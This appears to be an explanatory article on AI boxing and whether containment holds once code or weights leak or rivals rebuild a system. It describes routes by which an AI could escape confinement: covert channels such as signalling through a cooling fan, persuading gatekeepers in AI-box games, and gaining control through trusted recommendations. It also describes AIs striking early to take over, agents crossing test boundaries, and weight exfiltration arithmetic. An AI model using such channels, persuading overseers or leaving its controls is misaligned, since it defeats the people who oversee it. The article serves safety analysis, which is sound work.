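# Can AI boxing hold once the code leaks or others can rebuild the system?

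## What AI boxing is and what a boxed system consists of

AI boxing is the practice, or more often the proposal, of running a powerful AI system in an isolated environment with restricted channels to people, networks and machines, so that it cannot act on the wider world. It is also called containment or confinement, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat the three terms as synonyms in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. Proponents fear that an AI at or above human ability might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that its makers would find out only once it could resist correction. Boxing the system might let them find out earlier.

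The simplest physical box is a set of computers in a locked room with no cable or radio link to any other network, a separation that security engineers call an air gap. Software adds a sandbox that limits the files and processes the AI can reach, monitors that record its activity, and tripwires that shut it down if it does something forbidden. A few people, called gatekeepers, read the AI's output and decide what to do with it.

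Babcock and colleagues argued that an air gap is not enough by itself, because an AI with no internet connection could still tamper with its makers' tests, the monitoring, or the hardware. They also distrusted software isolation. When they searched a public database of known flaws, they found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They proposed stacking several dissimilar mechanisms so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole box.

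### The trade between isolation and usefulness

Isolating an AI completely is easy, but it makes the AI useless. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an AI on computers buried in a dozen metres of concrete, which would harm nobody but could not help cure cancer either.

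In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made the problem more precise by imagining a leakproof virtual world where people could develop an AI and study it before deciding whether to let it out. But an AI that is useful or even interesting to us must affect us, because we must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out of the box. The observers also decide whether to release the AI, so an AI that knows about them can influence that decision by shaping what they see. Chalmers inferred that a leakproof box would also have to keep out information about human beings. He thought this ideal was unattainable for a superintelligence but worth approximating with earlier, weaker systems. Today's language models fail this second condition before anyone boxes them, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

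Many designs fall between complete isolation and open internet access. The guidelines of Babcock and colleagues sort them into light, medium and heavy containment, according to how much usability a developer gives up for security. The best-known of these compromises is the oracle, a boxed AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the dangers come through the questioners, who can fall into traps, be manipulated or become dependent on the answers.

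An oracle's danger depends partly on how much information it can output. If it may answer only yes or no, each answer carries one bit, and twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possible messages. That leaves little room for persuasion, but it is also too little to convey the design of a new drug.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this point with an imaginary gatekeeper called Alice, the only person the AI may speak to. To get a miraculous technology out of the box, Alice must carry out steps she does not fully understand, and the AI then acts in the world through her. The argument holds even if the AI does not manipulate her, but it depends on her being unable to check what she is building, so its strength varies with the task. A mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line is much safer to take from an untrusted source than a molecule or a machine. But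 the products people would most want from a superintelligence mostly cannot be verified so easily.

### A literature about keeping the AI in

The idea of confining a program predates the worry about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data to its owner. Blocking obvious routes such as files and messages is not enough, because the program could encode information in the bill for its services. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, and another program could read the changes in the system's speed as a signal. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one not intended for communication at all. A suitable code can send a message reliably through any such effect, however faint, though perhaps very slowly. Total isolation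 would prevent all these leaks, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". His alternatives were to control every channel or, as a less demanding option, to limit how much could leak.

Writers on AI adapted this problem by treating the confined program as an adversary that might be cleverer than its guards, and the guards themselves as a channel through which it could escape. Yudkowsky devised a game to explore that weakness, in which one person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they converse by text. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. Real bribes and real threats are forbidden, the gatekeeper must keep talking for the full two hours, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. Yudkowsky framed the protocol around a very strong claim, that a superhuman mind could take over a human mind through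 a text-only terminal.

Yudkowsky played five games, two early and three later, according to LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*. Justin Corwin played another 26. Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* reports that both men talked their way out many times, but not every time. This evidence is thin. Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him, he has not published the conversations, and in one game the gatekeeper stood to lose only $20. Such a sample can't be used to estimate how often a human player would escape, let alone a real AI. But the games do weaken the assumption that a person who feels certain of refusing will in fact refuse, even when the other player is only human.

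After Chalmers, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy brought the two traditions together in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), which restated the leakproofing problem as one of computer security. He proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, which he said might delay the harm. IAI's *The AI containment problem*, an article on the same protocol, gives an example of the kind of covert channel Lampson had in mind, in which an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. The article calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and offers the protocol only in the hope of giving researchers a little more time. Babcock and colleagues agreed that containment is no long-term solution. They wanted to use it to test and develop AIs with more durable safety properties, such as a disposition to help their makers find and correct mistakes. Their earlier and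 less detailed paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), was also motivated by the need for testing, since a prudent team would test an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that performs at a human level or better on most intellectual tasks) extensively before using it.

Some critics went further and argued that strict containment is impossible. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) drew on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot calculate. Such an argument starts by assuming that a checker could determine, for every program, whether running it would ever cause harm. For any program P, someone could write a second program that simulates P until P finishes and then does something harmful. The checker would classify the second program as harmful exactly when P finishes, so it would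 solve the halting problem (deciding for every program whether it ever stops). Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

The mathematics is sound but has limited relevance to boxing. It shows that no checker can be right about every program, but a cautious gatekeeper doesn't need such a checker if they refuse whatever they cannot verify. Lampson had already allowed for this by accepting that a program that works when free might not work under confinement, so long as it cannot leak. These refusals make the system less useful, which is the trade-off Chalmers described.

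These authors disagree on much, but they all ask whether people can keep the AI inside the box from getting out or from affecting the outside world from within. Meanwhile, *If Anyone Builds It* observes that developers now work hard to connect their systems to the internet, email and other software instead of isolating them, because access makes the systems more profitable. In 2026, developers' own AI agents also crossed the boundaries of tests the developers were running them in.

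### The parts of a modern AI system

A present-day AI system has several parts, which are in different places and leak in different ways. The older literature often describes "the AI" as one thing in one place.

Developers write source code, the programs that train and run a model, along with the software around it. The code specifies a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At first the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. The training program then feeds the model data, initially mostly text split into word fragments called tokens. After each batch, it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. Later rounds use worked examples and tasks with graded answers. By the end of training, nearly all of the model's abilities are in the weights rather than the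 code.

Training and running the model both use compute, meaning the computing hardware and the operations it performs. The remaining part is know-how, which consists of the methods, settings and practical skill needed to train a comparable model, whether or not anyone has written them down. Much of it is knowledge of what goes wrong, such as which mixture of data spoils a model or why a training run failed after looking healthy for three weeks.

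An outsider who obtained only one of these parts would be in a very different position depending on which it was.

| Part | What an outsider with this part alone could do | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Study the design, copy its tricks and look for security flaws in the developer's tools | The trained model, and the data, compute and skill to produce one |
| Weights | Run the model once they have matching software and suitable hardware, and train it further for their own purposes | The means to build its successor, and perhaps the hardware to run many copies |
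| Training data | Use it to train a model of their own and infer what the original model has learnt | A good recipe for using the data, and the compute to carry it out |
| Know-how | Write comparable code afresh and avoid many costly dead ends | Compute, data and the time a training run takes |
| Compute | Run any model whose weights are public, or attempt a training run with published methods | The unpublished methods and the data that separate a leading model from an ordinary one |

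A model's weights are a file of numbers that does nothing without code to run it. But public software already runs the common designs, and the names and sizes of the blocks of numbers in a typical file reveal much of the model's structure. An unusual design would take more work to reconstruct, though far less than training the model again.

Anyone who copies a trained model's weights gets the result of the training run without paying for the run. By a common rule of thumb, training a model that uses all its weights on every token takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about 2 × N operations for each token it reads or writes. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and about 2 × 10¹¹ to produce one token, so the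 computation used in training could instead produce about 30 trillion tokens of output. At two bytes per weight, the whole model fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

Know-how is at the other extreme. It cannot be run, no single file contains it, and a thief would struggle to steal all of it. But a box cannot contain it, because the engineers who built the system carry it in their heads, and some of them will eventually take it to another employer.

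### Containing a copy and containing a capability

Lampson noted in 1973 that confinement constrains a program while it runs and is not an intrinsic property of the program. A box around one running copy of a model therefore does not constrain the same weights on another machine, or a different model that somebody else has trained to do the same things.

Whether the boxed copy stays inside is a separate question from whether an equivalent system exists outside. The first depends on the walls, channels and gatekeepers, which the boxing literature covers. The second depends on who else has the weights, or has enough know-how, data and compute to produce their own. An "equivalent" system can do the same dangerous things, even if it differs from the boxed one in every other respect.

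Whether a box holds and whether an equivalent system exists outside it are separate questions. A developer might contain its model for a year while a rival trains an equally capable one and connects it to outside systems without restriction. Or a model might escape a badly built box at a time when nobody else could have built its equal, in which case the box was the only barrier between that capability and the world. One event can also settle both questions: if the weights get out, through theft or the AI's own actions, a copy has left the box and an equivalent system exists outside it. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, that an AGI might be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, which makes such a leak serious.

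Someone else who has an equivalent system may box it too. The danger returns if they run it without adequate containment, which the first developer does not control. The boxing literature contains little about these other developers, an omission Kaj Sotala has criticised. A developer can inspect its own box, hire people to attack it and repair what they break, but it has no comparable way to find out what a competitor has trained or a stranger has downloaded.

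## Why containing one system may not contain the danger

Kaj Sotala's 2016 blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* pointed out that even if a cautious group contains its AI, the benefit may be limited if another group later builds one and deliberately sets it free. The argument can be written out as the following premises.

1. Someone can build an AI system that would cause a catastrophe if it acted freely.
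2. Other developers will become able to build an equivalent system.
3. At least one of them will fail to contain theirs, or will choose not to.
4. A single uncontained system is enough to cause the catastrophe.

If all four are true, the catastrophe comes even if the first developer's box holds forever. But they don't determine when it comes. If the others needed twenty years to catch up, the world would have twenty years to prepare, so how soon equivalent systems appear matters as much as whether they appear.

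### Whether boxing researchers already knew this

Sotala repeated the point in the comments under *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a post online by January 2018 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction). The post advised readers to prefer technical solutions because humanity seemed to have a better record with them than with political ones. Sotala objected that people who study only the technical problem may not notice when a social problem makes their solution unworkable. For example, researchers had debated how to keep an oracle in its box and how to make it want to stay there, but he argued that success would be useless if other people had reasons to let theirs out.

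Another commenter replied that everyone who had made a useful contribution to oracle research already knew that letting several organisations have an oracle for a significant time would end the world. The commenter said these researchers were asking what a group could do if it had the only oracle for six months. Sotala answered that the papers did not reflect this. He named four, by Chalmers; Yampolskiy; Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom; and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy. As far as he could find, they discussed only whether containment was feasible, which left the impression that feasible containment would be sufficient. He quoted the conclusion of the Armstrong paper, which is pessimistic about most of the methods it examines but ends by suggesting that humanity might survive the creation of superhuman AI.

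The commenter then narrowed the claim, counting Armstrong but not Yampolskiy among those who had made useful advances. The commenter added that such people could not have put their real aim in a serious academic journal in the 2010s, and that they also had reason to keep it out of public debate because it sounds like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

Anyone can check Sotala's side by reading the four papers. The reply would be hard to refute, because it depends on private beliefs and its author decided whose work counted as useful. But neither of them thought that one good box was enough. Sotala accepted that the other person might know the researchers' minds better, but said this only made him more frustrated, since popular discussion still treated "you can't box a superintelligence" as the main objection when much more compelling ones were available. The argument about other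 developers is more compelling in that it grants that the box works, so it does not depend on how persuasive a superintelligence would be or on what Yudkowsky's games prove.

### Building the system, and building it again

Anyone who proposes boxing an AI assumes that a dangerous system is possible. Some researchers doubt this. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, cite Bringsjord and colleagues, who think it far from certain that humans could ever create an AI with human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could design better and better successors until one was superintelligent.

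The argument does not require superintelligence, though. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala argued that an AI needs only a few "crucial capabilities" to be a major threat, and could be mediocre at everything else. His candidates were biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. A person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could, for example, start a world war. This lower threshold makes it more plausible that someone can build a dangerous system and that others will follow. But a weaker AI is also easier to stop, so it is less plausible that one such system would be enough for catastrophe.

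In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that if the leading group held back, others could still build a dangerous system. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so he expected several other groups to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. If the most powerful groups all held back, groups with less computing power would gain that ability later. He thought restraint would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

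His figure of two years was a guess, though we can partly check it against the measured lags between leading and following models. The number of followers is also uncertain. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported the view of several authors that a project to build AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, but they noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which outsiders might detect. If the investments are large enough, perhaps five companies could rebuild the system instead of five thousand, which would make it more plausible that all of them will be careful.

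### How an AI gets free without breaking out

Sotala described three routes by which an AI could gain the power to act in the world. It could escape, its owners could release it, or it could stay in its box while people carried out its recommendations. He called these scenarios disjunctive because any one route is sufficient, so a developer who blocks only one leaves the others open. Security engineering deals mainly with escape. Sotala gave four motives for releasing an AI.

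Profit or competition is the motive with the most evidence. A business whose AI makes decisions directly can act faster and pay fewer people than a rival whose managers approve each step, so the rival comes under pressure to remove the approvals. This has already happened in high-frequency trading, where, as Sotala and Yampolskiy noted, algorithms decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to intervene. They expected the same in any broad field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need for speed. They also cited the United States military's plan to move from having people "in the loop", where a robot may take potentially lethal action only on a human order, to having them "on the loop", where they supervise and step in if something goes wrong. Operators of some missile-defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

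Sotala thought that large, established firms might hesitate to hand over control because a malfunction could ruin them. But their caution gives start-ups an opening to overtake them by accepting the risk. He cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, to show how much money firms will entrust to automated systems. These cases show that firms and armies give up human approval when it slows them down. They are weaker evidence about what the same organisations would do with a system they believed could kill everyone, since Knight Capital was mainly risking its own survival.

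Some developers might instead release an AI because they think it is wrong to confine a mind. Sotala suggested that a designer could come to see the AI as something like a child that deserved its freedom, even while knowing that it could not suffer.

Developers who are not greedy and hold no unusual moral views may still release an AI because they believe it is safe. They may think it is too weak to be a threat, or that they have successfully given it human values. If they are right, the release does no harm, so only mistaken confidence supports the argument. Sotala observed in 2016 that AI researchers used no confinement safeguards, which was reasonable given how far their systems were from general intelligence. The danger is that researchers will continue to work this way when it is no longer reasonable. Confinement tools could also create misplaced confidence. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw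 value in cheap, off-the-shelf containment software, because a team that produced AGI unexpectedly might have prepared nothing better, but they worried that teams would install it and feel they had done their duty.

The last of the four motives is desperation, which Sotala took from the economist James Miller. Someone who is dying, or losing a war, might free an AI while fully aware of the danger. Suppose their chance of survival is 1% without the AI's help and 5% with it. If they care mainly about surviving, they will release it, however many other people that puts at risk. In 2018 Sotala added crime and terrorism to the list of motives. In those cases, the person who frees the AI may want it to do damage.

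An AI that stays in its box can still end up in control. Sotala and Yampolskiy described APACHE, an expert system that gives doctors medical advice. As doctors come to trust such a system, they may routinely follow its recommendations and find it difficult to challenge them, until the system effectively determines clinical decisions. Officials have an extra reason to follow a system's recommendations, because it is hard to blame someone who did. An AI can gain power this way without a gatekeeper deciding to release it, so a rule against releasing it would not help.

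The premise requires only one of these things to happen, at one developer, at some time, so it is easy to believe when there are many developers and a long period. But Sotala's list shows only that people could have reasons to free an AI, not how often they would act on them. A handful of closely watched developers might go years without a release.

### Races and the price of caution

Sotala and Yampolskiy reported Miller's argument that each developer will take more risks as the number of developers grows, because it will reason that if it doesn't take a risk, somebody else might take it first. They added that a country that limits its own research might encourage others to speed up, because AGI promises a large economic and military advantage to whoever has it first.

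Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much effort to put into precautions, which slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how many precautions the winner took. If the leading team is only slightly ahead, a rival can overtake it by dropping a few of its own precautions, and the leader, expecting this, has reason to drop some too. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can raise the danger. Better information about each other's progress can also raise it, because a team that knows the race is close can tell when skipping precautions would help it win.

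The model assumes that only the winner matters and that safety always slows development. Developers in any race would keep a precaution that had no drawbacks, but boxing makes a system less useful, and Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that this drawback makes it less likely that every developer will adopt external constraints of any kind.

### Whether one uncontained system is enough

The premise most open to challenge is that one uncontained system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sotala himself gave a reason to doubt this, observing that how skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on the world's defences. If many organisations have comparable systems, a rogue AI faces opponents with similar abilities and probably far more hardware, so it might do some damage and then lose.

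Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed several proposals of this kind, which they called AGI enforcement. J. Storrs Hall expected a great variety of AGIs, with the well-designed ones keeping the unsafe ones in check. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would police one another. Armstrong suggested a chain in which humans check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, that AI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. He admitted that the chain could break at any link.

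Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that AGIs policing one another might catch a single AI that went wrong, but they saw two ways this could fail. First, most of the AGIs might have the same flaw, which would make those doing the policing as dangerous as the AI they were meant to catch. This is a serious possibility if developers train their systems by similar methods on similar data. Second, a more sophisticated AI might improve too quickly for the policing network to respond, even if that network were a hundred times more intelligent than one made up only of humans.

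Boxing also makes an AI less useful for defence. A boxed AI cannot patrol a computer network or answer an attack within seconds, because everything it does must pass through a human gatekeeper. It could still help against slower threats, such as by finding software flaws and proposing repairs for people to check before attackers exploit the flaws. But to stop a fast attacker, defenders would have to give their own AIs direct access to the outside world, and they would need good reason to trust those AIs. A developer who counts on friendly AIs to stop a rogue one is therefore assuming that someone has learned how to make an AI trustworthy outside a box, which is a harder problem than containment.

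The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Sotala distinguished an AI that can take complete control of the world from one that can do serious damage on a global scale, which he defined as causing at least ten million deaths. Defenders might reliably prevent a takeover but still act too late to prevent damage on that scale.

Sotala also argued that rivals could make an AI strike sooner. If two AIs could each take over the world given enough preparation, waiting would make each one stronger but would also give the other more time to move first. Each would therefore have reason to act when its overall chance of success was highest, even if that chance was slim. In a scenario he called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems attack early and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Early attacks are easier to defeat than late ones but may happen more often, and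 he feared that the resulting turmoil would make it harder for institutions to cooperate and plan against the next attack.

With those qualifications, the premise is plausible if the AI is far more capable than any system its opponents have, but doubtful if it is only as capable as theirs. An uncontained system is therefore most dangerous if it appears while its owner is well ahead of everyone else, or if the defenders have kept their own systems boxed.

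### Ten projects with good boxes

The more developers have a dangerous system, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to contain it. Suppose that ten projects each have such a system, and that each has a 95% chance of keeping it contained for a year. These numbers are invented, since nobody has the data to estimate the real ones. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the probability that all ten hold for the year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over three years it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

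Now suppose one developer makes its box perfect. The other nine boxes are as likely to fail as before, so the chance that all ten hold for a year rises by only about three percentage points, to 0.95⁹, or 63%.

If each of n projects stays contained for a year with probability r, the chance that all of them stay contained for T years is r raised to the power n × T. For a given r, the chance therefore depends only on the total number of project-years. At 95% reliability, the chance of no failures falls to 50% after about 13.5 project-years. The next table varies the assumptions one at a time. In every row except the last, any containment failure counts as a catastrophe.

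| Assumption | Chance of no catastrophe in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent projects, each 95% reliable per year | 60% | 21% |
| One of the ten has a perfect box | 63% | 25% |
| All ten boxes are 99% reliable | 90% | 74% |
| All ten hold or fail together each year | 95% | 86% |
| The number of projects doubles every year | 60% | 3% |
| Only one failure in ten leads to catastrophe | 95% | 86% |

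The one-year result depends most on the assumption that the projects fail independently. If all ten used the same containment software, and it either worked for all of them or for none, the chance that all ten would hold for a year would be 95%. If no two projects ever failed in the same year, it would be 50%. The true figure must lie between these limits however the failures are related, so the 60% that assumes independence is near the pessimistic end. Shared software would not change the expected number of failures, which is one every two years, but all ten projects would fail at once, leaving no careful developer to help with the defence. A race would lower each project's 95% chance of containing its system.

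Assuming equal reliability is optimistic, because for a given average, the chance that every box holds is highest when all are equally reliable. If nine projects are 99% reliable and the tenth only 50%, that chance falls to 46%. Perfecting one of the nine would add less than half a percentage point, while improving the tenth to 95% would raise the chance to 87%. A safety-minded developer among the nine would therefore do more good by giving its containment methods to its most careless competitor than by improving its own box.

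The number of projects is unlikely to stay fixed either. If a leader is alone for the first year, two followers join in the second and seven more in the third, they accumulate fourteen project-years, and the three-year figure is 49% instead of 21%. A longer lag helps because it removes project-years early in the period. Reliability could also change with time. If every weakness in a box showed up in the first year, projects that survived that year would be safe afterwards, and the three-year figure would stay at 60%.

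The last row of the table shows how much depends on the defenders. If they can stop nine out of ten uncontained systems before any catastrophe, the world is as safe with ten mediocre boxes as it would be with one box of the same quality and no defence.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum mapped the routes to catastrophe with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to analyse accidents at nuclear power stations. The accident is at the top, and the events that could cause it branch out below, joined by an AND where all of them must happen and an OR where any one is enough.

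The accident they describe is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has gained enough power to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen. It must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, somebody must build the initial AI that starts the process, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and it must not be deterred from acting on unsafe ones. They use "containment" more broadly than the boxing literature does, to cover anything that stops an AI from gaining such power, including limits on its self-improvement and policing by other AIs.

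Their diagram gives two ways for containment to fail when an AI is already superintelligent. Either the AI escapes, or its developers never contained it, perhaps because they were unable to, believed it would not work, or wanted the AI to become dominant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of projects use no containment and that the AI escapes from 10% of the rest. Containment then fails in 28% of projects. Giving a perfect box to every developer willing to use one would reduce this only to 20%.

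Six conditions must all hold for one project to end in catastrophe, which looks reassuring. Sotala's list looks alarming because any one of its routes is enough. The lists are compatible, because the first covers a single project and the second covers the many opportunities for catastrophe across the world. If each of the six conditions had a 60% chance of holding, independently of the others, a single project would have about a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. With ten separate projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 38%. But some conditions are common to all developers. If superintelligence is impossible for one, it is impossible for all, and accounting for that shared condition lowers the figure to 33%. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities themselves, because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

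Their tree also links each kind of failure to different remedies. Better confinement, or policing by other AIs, makes escape less likely. Barrett and Baum proposed review boards to monitor research and require some form of containment for projects that would otherwise use none. But one country's board may have no authority over research in another, and any board can overlook a project that operates in secret.

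## Leaked source code and stolen weights

The quickest way for a second developer to get an equivalent system is to copy the first one. The files they would need have changed since people first proposed boxing AI, because an AI's abilities are now mostly in its weights rather than its source code.

### When the code was the AI

*How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a post online by April 2014, imagines research agencies in 2040 funding a crash programme to build a superhuman AI. Its author expected the first AIs from such a project to be weak enough for researchers to contain and study for several years. The proposed precautions include monitoring the AI's source code, freezing all computation if too much of the code changes too fast, and keeping extremely strict control over copies of the code.

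These precautions make the most sense if an AI's abilities all come from its source code. For decades, many AI researchers wrote knowledge and rules of reasoning into their programs by hand, so anyone with a program's source code had everything it could do. Writers who worried about self-improvement likewise imagined an AI that became more intelligent by rewriting its own source code. On this view, someone who takes a boxed AI's code and uses it elsewhere has partly let the AI out, which is more dangerous the less anyone understands the code. Even a developer who never releases the boxed AI could do this accidentally by reusing its code in a later system that runs without a box.

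The post also mentions AIs made by simulating a human brain, which are closer to today's models. The program that simulates nerve cells might be fairly short and could run anybody's brain, so nearly everything particular to one mind would be in the scan. A language model's weights are like that scan. A developer can train a weak model and a powerful one with almost the same program by changing the model's size, the data and the length of the training run. The old warning about code therefore applies even more strongly to weights today, because anyone who runs the weights on another machine has released nearly the whole system.

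### What each leak gives its holder

An outsider might obtain the code, the weights or both.

| Leak | What the holder can run | What the holder lacks | Why nobody can recall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | The developer's tools, and the training program on whatever data and hardware the holder has | The trained model, and the money and time to train one | It takes seconds to copy, and readers remember the ideas |
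| Weights only | The model, using public software or a program written to fit it | The developer's surrounding tools and its recipe for the next model | Each copy works without any contact with the developer |
| Code and weights | The whole system much as its developer runs it, including further training | The developer's staff, and hardware on the same scale | Both reasons apply |

In March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, but no model weights. On 30 March it uploaded version 2.1.88 to npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. Companies usually scramble private code before distributing it, but *Inside Claude Code* explains that this version included a file that let people unscramble it. InfoQ (2026) reported that a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, discovered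 the mistake on 31 March, and that within hours people had archived the complete code in several public repositories. Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak contained around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, but not the weights of the Claude model. The code was for a harness, the software around a model that instructs it on how to use other tools and sets some of the limits on its behaviour. Anthropic blamed human error and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

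The leak still mattered commercially, because at least some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness. VentureBeat called the code "a literal blueprint" for competitors who want to build a similar product. Roy Paz, a security researcher Nolan interviewed, thought details of Anthropic's internal systems could also help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards. But nobody obtained a copy of Claude. Customers had already been running the scrambled version of the harness on their own computers, while the model it calls stayed on servers that Anthropic could control.

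A leak of training code would be more serious, since it could show a competitor how the developer prepares its data and keeps thousands of machines working together. The competitor would still have to pay for a training run. The American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Leaked code can reduce the cost by preventing failed attempts, and it saves the most money for a competitor that has the hardware but lacks experience.

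The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded. Hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on ordinary laptops and were training them further. In July, a few months after the leak, Meta itself released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

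RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both models were far weaker than the systems that worry writers on boxing, so the cases provide evidence about how leaks spread but little about how much damage a dangerous model would do.

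Someone who has only the weights needs hardware to run them, and RAND estimated in 2024 that running them would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They can do this without the developer's permission or safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record or refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that thieves can also remove the model's safety training.

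A thief with only the weights could train the model further using public tools, but having the original training code and settings as well would make it easier to resume where the developer stopped and to build a successor. This matters more for commercial competition than for safety. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon keeps that ability, and it becomes less dangerous only if the world's defences improve.

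Nobody can reliably recall leaked code or weights, because copying leaves the original intact and the developer cannot know who has a copy. Courts can order websites to remove the files, and fear of lawsuits may keep large companies from using them, but neither does much to stop someone who keeps a private copy.

### The hardware to run a stolen model

By 2024, the weights of leading models could already take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND. A model with a trillion parameters, another word for weights, takes up one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), if each is stored in one byte. One server can hold eight AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. With 141 GB of memory each, they have 1,128 GB in total. The model just fits, leaving 128 GB for the text it is processing and for intermediate results. Cloud companies rent such servers by the hour.

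The same eight chips would take far too long to train the model. If the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens and used every weight on every token, the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, the server would need almost 1,200 years. But it could run the trained model faster than most people read. If each chip can read 4.8 TB a second from its memory, the server could read all the weights about 38 times a second, and so write up to 38 tokens a second in a single conversation.

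A thief with one server still has far less computing power than a developer with hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The thief could hold a limited number of conversations at once, or have the model work on a few problems, but could not run a million copies. How much this limits the danger depends on the task. Manipulating a country's population through individual conversations would take a great deal of hardware, while finding one serious flaw in widely used software might take very little.

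### How long the files take to leave

Weights are much larger than code, so they are harder to copy out over a network. At 100 megabytes (MB) a second, a terabyte takes about 2.8 hours. The next table compares transfer times for a terabyte of weights and a 50 MB code base at several speeds.

| Outgoing speed | 50 MB of code | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | Half a second | 2.8 hours |
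| 1 MB per second | 50 seconds | 11.6 days |
| 50 bytes per second | 11.6 days | About 630 years |

The 50 MB example is realistic, since *Anthropic Unintentionally Reveals Claude Code Source Code in Security Breach* (Miller, 2026) put the leaked material at about 60 MB. That would have taken a minute to transfer at 1 MB a second.

These differences are the reason for egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. That is 1% of the trillion-parameter model's weights, but 200 times the size of the 50 MB code base. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses egress limits to protect its weights.

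The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and possible to introduce without much inconvenience to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The answer depends partly on how much data a developer needs to send out. At about four bytes of text per token, a limit of 1 MB a second allows 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A research group might hardly notice that limit, but a service with millions of customers could not operate under it. If the service needed 100 MB a second, a thief who used 1% of that traffic unnoticed could take the whole terabyte in 11.6 days.

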